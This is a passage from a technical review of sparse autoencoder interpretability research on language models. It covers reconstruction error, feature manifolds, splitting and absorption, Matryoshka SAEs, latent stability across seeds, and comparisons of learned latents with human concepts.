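Dictionaries learn common features first, so many of the missing ones may be rare in the training text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon* by training SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They compared these with public SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on general text for the same Gemma 2 models.

The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than the general SAEs and did less damage to the model's predictions. They also learned specialized latents, including ones for infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste. The general SAEs' latents that fired on medical text included ones for the word "often" and forms of "get". Both groups of examples had high scores for how well their labels predicted activity, so the improvement was in how specific the latents were. The examples were selected,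 and SAEs trained this way lose coverage of everything outside medicine.

The medical SAEs left less error than the general ones, and a larger share of it was nonlinear, as one would expect if they had learned features that the general SAEs had left in the linearly predictable part. O'Neill and colleagues' phrase "nonlinear fraction" can mislead because the quantity they define is a share of the activation's variance, not of the error. If the error falls from 25% of the variance to 12%, and its nonlinear part falls from 12.5% of the variance to 9%, the nonlinear share of the error rises from half to three quarters even though the amount of nonlinear error falls.

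The study is good evidence that some dark matter consists of concepts that already have names. O'Neill and colleagues cite similar evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list all of London's boroughs even though its largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. But they go too far in concluding that a medical SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, since their SAEs still left some reconstruction error.

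### Circles and other shapes

Training on more suitable text may not help if a feature isn't a single direction. Engels and others had found that Mistral and Llama models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports similar shapes for other concepts in Llama 3.1, including a curved surface for colors on which hue runs in a loop and lightness varies separately. The model uses these shapes. Moving an activation smoothly from the region for Wednesday to the region for Thursday smoothly changed the model's answers.

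A circle needs two dimensions, but an SAE can still reconstruct it. Put Monday at (1, 0) and space the other days evenly around the circle, so that Wednesday is at about (−0.22, 0.97). Four latents pointing right, up, left and down are enough:

$$0.22\,(-1,0) + 0.97\,(0,1) = (-0.22,\,0.97)$$

The dictionary reconstructs every day exactly, with at most two latents active. However, the latent pointing up fires on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and the one pointing left fires from Wednesday to Saturday, so neither latent's label would show that the days lie on a circle.

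If only one latent can be active at any point on the circle, each latent must cover its own arc. With five evenly spaced directions, the average squared error is about 12% of the squared length. It falls to 5% with eight directions and 1.3% with sixteen. The SAE can keep lowering its loss by dividing the circle more finely, although this reveals nothing new about the model.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worried that an SAE could use so many latents to divide up one feature manifold that it crowds out other features. Suppose a circular feature appears on one token in a hundred, and another latent for it would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.001. That latent would reduce the average loss by 0.00001 per token. If missing a feature that appears on one token in a million adds 1 to the loss on that token,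 a latent for that feature would reduce the average loss by at most 0.000001. The SAE therefore does better by using the latent to divide the circle further.

In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common multidimensional feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million learned only 3 million features. It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. When the researchers trained SAEs on shapes whose points also varied in distance from the center, extra latents soon stopped helping, and they think real features may resemble these shapes. But if one feature does crowd out others, a circular feature could leave almost no error itself while causing the dictionary to miss ordinary features.

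Zaher and colleagues tested whether the shape of the activations affects the total reconstruction error. For each layer of the Gemma models, they estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy locally and how strongly they curve. These estimates predicted how quickly error fell as dictionary width increased, even in blocks of layers held out from the fit, where predictions from depth alone did poorly. Among the six layers with a fitted error floor, the more curved layers within each model had higher floors.

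Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also made 150 artificial shapes in which the two varied independently. For most of these shapes, dimension mainly determined how quickly a wider dictionary reduced the error, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the widest dictionary. SAEs reconstructed the flat shapes almost perfectly.

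These results make shape a plausible cause of some persistent error, but they don't establish a permanent floor on the error, and Zaher and colleagues say so. Curvature alone isn't enough to create one. The days of the week form a circle, which curves everywhere, but two active latents reconstruct it exactly because it lies in a plane. The difficulty comes from shapes that bend through more dimensions than the active latents can cover.

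### Error nodes

The error also appears when researchers try to trace how a model arrives at a particular answer. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how strongly each latent influences later latents and the output. Because the latents don't add up to the full activation, researchers add an error node to represent the missing vector $e$. *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses such nodes with SAEs. Other graphs use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a part of the model computes instead of reconstructing a single activation.

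If $g$ is the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases the score of some answer, then to a first approximation the activation contributes

$$g\cdot x = g\cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(g\cdot d_i) + g\cdot e.$$

The sum has one term for each latent and a last term for the error node. Suppose the total is 5, with 3.5 from labelled latents, 1.5 from the error node and nothing from the offset. Then 30% of the influence on this answer comes from something the dictionary doesn't describe. Shi and colleagues list the causal weight of error nodes as a characteristic problem of these graphs.

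An unlabelled latent adds the same direction every time it fires, so people can collect examples and look for a pattern, but an error node's vector is different on every token. The error may also combine missing features whose effects cancel. If one contributes +3 and another −3, the node seems to have no influence. A small contribution from the error node therefore doesn't show that the missing features were irrelevant to the answer.

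Some of the missing information may be in the dictionaries for earlier parts of the model. Engels and colleagues predicted one SAE's error from the reconstructions of individual earlier components, and each reconstruction explained between 6% and 10% of the error. These predictions could make a graph a little more complete, but most of the error stayed unexplained.

### Four readings of the same number

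The error could consist of unlearned ordinary features, failures of the encoder, structure of the wrong shape, or concepts foreign to people. Each can produce an error of about 12%:

| Reading | An example that leaves about 12% | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned ordinary features | 120 rare features without latents, each with 0.1% of the variance | A wider dictionary, or text in which they are common |
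| Encoder failure | The right latents fire, but each is 35% too weak | A better encoder with the same dictionary |
| Structure of the wrong shape | One latent at a time covers a circle, from a choice of five | More active latents, or a dictionary designed for circles |
| Foreign concepts | 120 rare features without latents, each with 0.1% of the variance, for which no person has a concept | A wider dictionary, or text in which they are common |

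The size of the error is the same in every row, so it can't show which reading is correct. Researchers can distinguish the first three readings by how the error responds to different changes, but none of these changes can distinguish the first reading from the last, because neither the SAE's loss nor any measure of error depends on whether people have the concept.

The best-supported explanation for part of the error is that the dictionary hasn't learned some ordinary features. This fits the linear predictions, the decline in error as the dictionary widens, and the medical study. It doesn't obviously explain a nonlinear part of the error that stays constant as the dictionary grows, unless the linear map is misclassifying some of the unlearned features.

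The evidence for encoder failure is mixed. Engels and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a better code with the same number of active latents. This reduced the total error by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. A weak encoder thus accounts for little of the error, though the dictionary's directions may be slightly wrong, which no encoder can fix. Nor would a better reconstruction show that an SAE had found the right features. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark with known features on which a stronger encoder lowered the error by exploiting overlaps between the true directions, without recovering the features. Korznikov and colleagues likewise showed with artificial data that explained variance can be high when an SAE has recovered almost no features.

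Results from the Gemma layers and the artificial surfaces support the explanation based on shape. But this explanation is hard to separate from the first if common shapes use up latents, leaving too few for rarer features.

No experiment so far specifically supports foreign concepts as an explanation for the error. A foreign concept that is common and has its own direction should get a latent, which would put it in the dictionary rather than the error. The error would contain more than its share of foreign concepts only if they tend to be rare or to lack their own direction, which may be true but hasn't been measured. The nearest thing to evidence is that latents trained on nonlinear error are less interpretable, but the difference is five points and could easily come from noisier training data.

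A more direct test would be to train a second dictionary on the error and compare its latents with equally common latents from the first. If the latents from the error were still much harder to describe, rarity could not be the reason. Researchers could then check whether the latents that are hardest to describe reappear in other dictionaries and have specific effects on the model.

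## Why do different dictionaries give different features?

SAEs trained on the same model learn different latents depending on the width of the dictionary, the type of SAE, and even the random initialization. Since the model is the same, these differences must come from the SAEs. They make it harder to check whether a latent from one dictionary reappears in another. They also mean that an accurate label may reflect the way one dictionary divides up the model's activity rather than the model's own divisions.

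### Three colors and three shapes

Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that one latent in a small dictionary is often replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and they called this feature splitting. For example, a latent for mathematics may become separate latents for algebra and geometry.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use an example from Smith to explain the pressure behind such changes. Suppose a model represents colored shapes with six directions, three for colors (red, green and blue) and three for shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary with six latents can learn these directions, but it then needs two active latents for each object, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can learn one for each combination of color and shape, and then needs only one active latent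 per object.

If the directions have length one and are perpendicular, both dictionaries reconstruct a blue square exactly:

$$1\cdot d_{\text{blue}} + 1\cdot d_{\text{square}} \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{d_{\text{blue}}+d_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The combined latent lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41 and the number of active latents from two to one. In a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty, the combined latent frees one of the $k$ active latents to represent something else.

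Giving each combination of ten colors and ten shapes its own latent takes 100 latents, compared with 20 for representing the colors and shapes separately. A narrow dictionary usually has better uses for its latents, but a larger one has room for the combinations.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call this case feature composition, because it merges independent concepts. They use "splitting" only for a general concept that breaks into special cases, as "punctuation mark" breaks into "comma", "period" and "question mark". The saving works the same way in both cases.

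Every label in the nine-latent dictionary would be accurate, but the labels wouldn't show that the model represents blue squares and blue triangles with a shared direction. Removing blue from the model's activity would require switching off three latents, which would also remove the shapes.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) asks whether splitting ever stops as the dictionary grows. It analyzes an idealized SAE that has an L1 penalty and always finds the best code instead of relying on an encoder. If an activation uses two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing at that activation would reconstruct it equally well with less total activity. With unlimited width, one optimal dictionary therefore has a latent for every activation, which is the structureless limit that Gao and colleagues described.

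An SAE needs fewer latents when many activations lie on the same ray from its offset, because one latent can cover them all by firing at different strengths. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on artificial data shaped like a cross, the dictionary used only four, one for each arm.

Splitting also stops when the remaining errors are small. Dorrell sets the penalty at $2\lambda$ per unit of activity. Suppose the error on some activation has length $r$, and a new latent pointing along that error fires with strength $a$. The loss on that activation changes by

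$$(r-a)^2 + 2\lambda a - r^2 \;=\; a^2 - 2a(r-\lambda),$$

which can be negative only if $r$ is greater than $\lambda$. So a new latent is worth having until every error is shorter than $\lambda$. Language model activations presumably point in far too many directions for any practical dictionary to reach that stage.

### Absorption and the first letter of a word

An SAE can make the same kind of saving without any extra latents when one feature implies another. Every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Suppose a model has a direction for each, again perpendicular and of length one, and the SAE has two latents to spend on them:

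| Word | Latents that should fire | L1 penalty | Latents that fire after absorption | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | "starts with S" | 1 | "starts with S" | 1 |
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | 2 | "short", with both directions merged into it | 1.41 |

A dictionary can represent the word "short" with both a general "starts with S" latent and a specific "short" latent, or with the specific latent alone if it also encodes the first letter. Both arrangements give perfect reconstructions, but the second is sparser. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this "feature absorption", because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature. The general latent then appears to mean "starts with S" and fires on most such words, but it doesn't fire on "short".

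Merging lowers the total strength even when the directions aren't perpendicular. If their cosine similarity is $c$, the merged latent has a strength of $\sqrt{2+2c}$, which is less than 2 unless the two directions are identical.

Chanin and colleagues first trained an SAE on artificial data with four perpendicular features, one of which was present 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered the two independent features perfectly.

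They looked for absorption in Gemma 2 by giving the model prompts that state the first letters of some example words and then ask for the first letter of another. The right answer is always clear, which makes the task unusually good for finding gaps. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the word in question to establish what information was there. They then compared the probe with the best latent from each SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. The SAEs they used had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

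No SAE matched the probes at identifying a word's first letter. In the sparser SAEs, a first-letter latent was usually right when it fired, but it missed many words that start with its letter. In the less sparse ones, it caught more of those words but also fired on words that start with other letters.

One SAE had a clear "starts with S" latent that didn't fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. Instead, a different latent fired, one that responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT". Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

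Ablating the "short" latent had a far larger effect on the model's answer than ablating any other. When Chanin and colleagues removed only the probe's direction from that latent, ablating what was left had no significant effect. So the model was getting the letter from a latent that anyone would have labelled as the word "short".

They measured how often this happens in four steps:

1. Find the latent, or the few latents, that together best identify a given first letter.
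2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. For each such word, ablate the active latents to find the one with the most influence on the model's answer.
4. Count the word as absorbed if that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The effect in the last step is the change in the model's score for the right letter relative to its average score for the wrong ones. The absorption rate is then

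$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words absorbed}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries, with no obvious pattern across layers. They chose the measure's thresholds by inspecting cases, but it probably undercounts absorption because it leaves out words that several latents absorb together and words on which the general latent fires weakly rather than not at all. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of the Gemma model, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

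They consider ordinary splitting less of a problem than absorption. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with uppercase L and lowercase l, and anyone looking for "starts with L" could easily find both. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks complete.

Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". The argument uses a condition on optimal dictionaries, which implies that no latent can fire only when another is already firing. Latents for "dog" and "labrador" break this rule, since every labrador is a dog. The dictionary can replace this hierarchy with categories that never overlap, either by learning a latent for each breed (splitting) or by narrowing "dog" to "any dog except a labrador" (absorption).

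Sparse dictionaries break up hierarchies of concepts even when the model has them. A dictionary without a general latent for dogs is therefore poor evidence that the model has no general concept of a dog.

Dorrell checked the condition on 14 million pairs of latents, drawn from about 3,700 frequently active ones in a public SAE for GPT-2, and found no violations on the kind of text used to train the SAE. Some pairs violated it on French text, German text and code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loanwords was active so widely that it was on whenever a certain grammatical latent was. How a dictionary divides a hierarchy therefore depends on its training text. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an SAE to be optimal.

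### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

If splitting and absorption were the only effects of width, a larger dictionary would contain the same information as a smaller one, divided into finer pieces. Leask and colleagues tested this by inserting latents from one SAE into another, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope.

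Adding a single latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one sometimes improved the reconstruction, because the latent carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Sometimes it made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already captured that information and the reconstruction then included it twice. The cosine similarity between the added latent and its closest match in the smaller SAE predicted the outcome fairly well. For GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction.

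By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all the new latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's own error was 18% lower.

The remaining latents mostly re-encoded information the smaller SAE already captured. Swapping them in for their counterparts almost always lowered the number of active latents. Some resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

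Leask and colleagues decomposed such latents by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions of the first. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The components of a rugby latent included Ireland and words starting with R. One would expect these first-letter components if the Einstein and rugby latents had absorbed first-letter features, as the "short" latent did.

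A language model given only the labels of the parts picked the original latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents in an SAE of about the same size trained directly on GPT-2.

Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Their evidence that the small dictionaries they studied are incomplete is strong, but the evidence that latents in larger dictionaries are only combinations is weaker. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Like any SAE, a meta-SAE also favors sparse sums, so it would probably find a way to split even a direction that the model uses as a single unit.

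They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. In their own tests, the width that gave the best single latent for a concept varied across datasets.

### Different random seeds

An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a seed. If training leads to a single best dictionary, changing the seed should make no difference.

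In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the latents in each pair one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

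SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. On a small Pythia model, SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42%. Training more SAEs on Pythia increased the fraction of latents with a match only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

A latent's label gives little indication of whether an SAE trained from a different seed will have a similar latent. One latent on Pythia had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. The label describes a category people can recognize, but the second SAE had no latent for it.

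The cutoff of 0.7 makes the percentages somewhat arbitrary. In the example with colors and shapes, a "blue" latent and a "blue square" latent have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so they would barely count as shared. If "large" is added as a third attribute of the same strength, the resulting "large blue square" latent has a similarity of only 0.58 with "blue". It would count as unshared if "blue" were its nearest counterpart, even though it consists entirely of familiar parts.

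Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap between seeds fell in wider dictionaries and in those with more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94% of latents when they compared SAEs of equal size, since theirs used an L1 penalty and were mostly smaller. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so overlap within that collection may be misleading.

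The encoder's design also affects which features an SAE learns. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows that an SAE that uses the same normalized weights for encoding and decoding, with no offset, tends to learn perpendicular directions for latents that fire together. Adding an offset or giving the encoder its own weights lets those directions overlap.

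### Stable latents and shared subspaces

The 70% of latents that fail to recur may not all matter equally. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore measured how often each latent recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a latent with a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did.

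About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, and the average latent reappeared in about three quarters of the SAEs. These figures are more encouraging than those for Llama, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and model, and they compared only decoder directions. They also trained several types of SAE on the same layer:

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
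|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.86 | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3.4% | 62% |

Gerasimov and colleagues see a trade-off in which the ReLU SAE is more stable but reconstructs less accurately. Worse reconstruction can't fully explain the added stability, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 explain about the same variance but still differ considerably in stability. The L1 penalty also breaks ties between equally accurate codes, which may reduce the number of equally good dictionaries that training can reach. Longer training reduced the unstable share of the main TopK SAE to about 8%, where it leveled off.

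The unstable latents mattered much less to the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. If anything, this gave the unstable latents more total firings. Removing them still barely changed the explained variance and only modestly harmed the model's predictions, while removing the stable latents did considerably more harm.

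The labels of stable and unstable latents also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. This suggests that many of the latents that fail to recur respond to bits of spelling, capital letters or punctuation. We wouldn't expect this if unstable latents mostly represented concepts beyond human understanding.

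Gerasimov and colleagues also propose a reason why these latents change from run to run. If a set of features all lie in one plane, three latents pointing at 0°, 120° and 240° can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two of them active. Three latents at 60°, 180° and 300° can do so equally well. The closest latents from the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none would count as shared, even though both sets span the same plane.

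One experiment used artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered nearly all of the 80 each time, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing with another seed.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of one SAE's unstable latents accounted well for another SAE's unstable latents. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents in one SAE worked almost as well on another. However, these latents still spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. That is far less specific than a plane, and even two unrelated regions of that size would overlap a lot. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable latents may have other causes.

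Stability helps distinguish a trained model from a random one, which labels alone can't do. When the researchers trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many labels still scored well.

Measuring stability may also help make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the latents most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

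But a latent can recur every time and still be an artifact of the method. In the example with colors and shapes, the sparsity penalty would push every seed toward the same nine combinations, so all nine latents would be stable. The latent for "starts with S, except in the word 'short'" would be stable for the same reason. Agreement between seeds shows that a latent doesn't depend on chance, but it can't rule out an effect of the sparsity penalty, because the SAEs are all trained to produce sparse codes. A rare latent can also matter in the few cases where it fires, even if it has little effect on ordinary text.

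### Matryoshka SAEs

If sparsity pushes general features out of large dictionaries, one solution is to change the loss so that they are worth keeping. Bussmann and colleagues do this with Matryoshka SAEs, which they named after Russian nesting dolls. The first few latents form a small dictionary, which lies inside a larger one, and so on up to the full width. Each of these dictionaries has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

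$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes. (The full loss has a further term that keeps latents from becoming inactive.)

The example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent, and the full dictionary contains both that latent and the one for "short". If the "starts with S" latent fires on "short", the inner dictionary misses only the part specific to the word, for a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the inner dictionary misses both parts, for a squared error of 2. The full dictionary reconstructs "short" perfectly in both cases, so absorption increases the total reconstruction error here but not in an ordinary SAE.

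On artificial data with a tree of features, the Matryoshka SAE kept its general latents active, while an ordinary SAE absorbed them. Bussmann and colleagues also saw this absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

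On Gemma 2, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary SAEs and fewer latents that resembled each other, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. They were also better at identifying concepts and removing them selectively. These scores often held up or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs' scores tended to fall.

Still, the inner dictionaries can distort general features. Suppose that "short" makes up a tenth of all words starting with S, and that the general latent always fires at the same strength. The inner dictionary can't represent "short" separately, so its error is slightly lower if its one latent points partly in the "short" direction. With the two losses weighted equally, the best direction for the general latent includes about 5% of the "short" direction, which lowers the total error from 0.100 to 0.095. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a similar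 experiment with one general feature and three special cases, in which training moved a Matryoshka SAE away from the correct solution it started with.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting requires more computation and doesn't guarantee the same latents across seeds or sparsity levels. A Matryoshka SAE also recovered few of the known features in the more realistic test by Korznikov and colleagues.

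A Matryoshka SAE has general latents because its loss rewards them. Researchers choose the sizes of the inner dictionaries, or the distribution from which those sizes are sampled during training, and that choice affects how general the early latents are. A neat hierarchy in such a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has the same hierarchy. The lack of a hierarchy in an ordinary dictionary is also weak evidence that the model has none.

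### The grain of a label

A label can describe a latent accurately and still give the wrong impression of the model's concepts. "Blue square" correctly describes when its latent fires, but the model in the example represents blue and square separately. Someone reading only the labels couldn't tell this, even if the label scored higher.

Splitting typically turns one familiar concept into several that are just as familiar. This shows that the level of detail depends on the dictionary, which would be true even if every concept in the model were human. People don't have one fixed set of concepts either. The same animal is a labrador, a dog and a pet, and a chemist distinguishes metals that most people would lump together. So the dictionary's failure to settle on one recognizable set doesn't show that the model's concepts are foreign to people.

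Absorption and composition can produce strange-looking latents even when the model's own features are ordinary. Absorption can produce a latent for "words starting with S, except 'short'", which isn't a category anyone uses, and composition can merge several unrelated attributes into a latent that may seem meaningless. A latent that is hard to describe in one dictionary is therefore a better candidate for a foreign concept if it keeps its form in dictionaries of other widths and types, not only in those trained with other seeds.

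To find out which level of detail the model itself uses, researchers have to intervene on the parts of a latent. Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the "short" latent and found that the latent no longer affected spelling. For "blue square", one could change only the blue component and check whether the model's answers about color change in the same way for squares, circles and triangles. If they do, the model is using blue as a separate variable, even if no latent in the dictionary is labeled "blue".

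## How closely do learned features match human concepts?

Researchers who test whether a model uses a concept such as "blue" choose that concept in advance. To find out how well a whole SAE dictionary matches human concepts, they need a separate record of the concepts people have, such as results from psychology experiments or an inventory of word meanings. Two studies from 2026 compare SAEs with such records.

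### Robins, penguins and sets of latents

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people how typical things are of their categories, and found, for example, that people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues later compared these ratings with the activations of language models. The activations grouped words into roughly the same categories as people do, but mostly failed to reproduce the rankings within each category.

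Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the comparison with SAEs. If latents are closer to human concepts than raw activations are, similarity measured with latents should be closer to human similarity. They put each word into the sentence "This is a ___" and recorded the set of latents active on it. For two words with sets $A$ and $B$, they measured

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

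which is the number of latents the words share divided by the number active on either word.

An algorithm then sorted the words into as many groups as there were human categories. Grouping by shared latents matched the human categories slightly less well than grouping by the cosine similarity of ordinary activations or embeddings. In most categories, the correlation between human typicality rankings and rankings by shared latents was near zero.

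Ordinary activations also failed the typicality test, so the failure isn't specific to SAEs. The latents' rankings resembled the activations' rankings more than they resembled the human ones, as we would expect if the SAE mostly preserved which words the model represents as similar.

The overlap measure is also crude. It ignores how strongly each latent fires, and it counts a latent for a grammatical role as much as one for feathers. It also depends on how many latents each word activates. Suppose "bird" and "robin" each activate 40 latents and share 20. Their overlap is 20/60, or 0.33. If "penguin" activates only 30 and shares 18 with "bird", its overlap is 18/52, or 0.35. The penguin would count as the more typical bird even though it shares fewer latents with "bird". The measure is therefore a poor guide to typicality, but the model might still represent typicality in some other way.

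Bolik and colleagues made a similar comparison of 30,000 longer snippets of ordinary text and found that those with similar sets of latents often shared a recognizable theme, such as political conferences.

### The yellow shovel

Bolik and colleagues also tested whether latents combine the way descriptions do. If latents correspond to the properties of a thing, those that fire on "shovel" should keep firing on "yellow shovel", and a few more should fire for the color. Sufficiently wide SAEs behaved much like this on artificial activations with known features.

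For the test on real models, the researchers built 200 sequences, each of which starts with a noun and adds up to five adjectives for properties such as color, size and condition. They looked only at latents active on the noun itself. If $S_0$ is the set active on the noun alone and $S_k$ the set active on the same noun after $k$ adjectives, the rate of lost latents is

$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}.$$

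If "shovel" activates 50 latents and 15 of them do not activate on the same word in "yellow shovel", the rate is 30%. The actual rates were typically between 20% and 60%. They rose with each added adjective and were often higher in later layers.

Feature absorption is one possible cause, but Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern. Bolik and colleagues also think interference between nearly perpendicular directions is too weak to explain such large losses.

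When the researchers applied the same SAE to earlier layers, they found that around 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had fired earlier, usually on the noun. At the layer where these latents stopped firing, about 80% of them had an input close to zero on the noun, so the model wasn't strongly suppressing them. The SAE for one layer covers only that layer's activations, and the model may already have used the missing information.

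Some latents may also have switched off appropriately. Adding "yellow" to "This is a shovel" changes both the word before "shovel" and the noun's position in the sentence. A latent that tracks either should change, even though the shovel hasn't. The 20–60% rate therefore probably overstates how much of the representation of the shovel itself is lost. The lost latents had slightly lower automated interpretability scores than those that stayed active, which Bolik and colleagues consider weak evidence that current labels describe them less well.

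The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model by current standards, but Bolik and colleagues report broadly similar trends in models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also note that adding adjectives is only one way to make a description more specific, so paraphrases might give different results. Still, the findings should worry anyone who treats an inactive latent as evidence that a concept is absent, because adding one harmless adjective can stop so many latents from activating.

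### When several latents make up one meaning

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared SAEs with HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts describe concepts in terms of basic units of meaning called sememes. They first asked which directions deserve to count as a model's own basic units, or "representational atoms". A good set of atoms should have high fidelity, meaning that it reconstructs the activations accurately, and high stability, meaning that its directions are distinct enough for each activation to have only one sparse decomposition. (Gerasimov and colleagues used "stable" for something else, a latent that reappears with different random seeds.)

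Stability rules out the ambiguity in the earlier example with three latents, where the codes (0.5, 0, 3) and (2.3, 2.4, 0) gave the same reconstruction. Let $K$ be the largest number of atoms active at once and $\mu$ the greatest similarity between any two atoms. The decomposition is unique if

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}.$$

To see why, suppose that two different codes, each with at most $K$ active atoms, produce the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves at most $2K$ atoms whose weighted sum is zero. Take the atom with the largest weight, $c$. Each of the others can contribute at most $\mu|c|$ along that atom's direction. Together they contribute at most $(2K-1)\mu|c|$, which is less than $|c|$, so they can't cancel it as a zero sum requires. In the earlier example, $K$ is 2 and the similarity would have to be below 1/3, but the directions (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity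 of 0.8.

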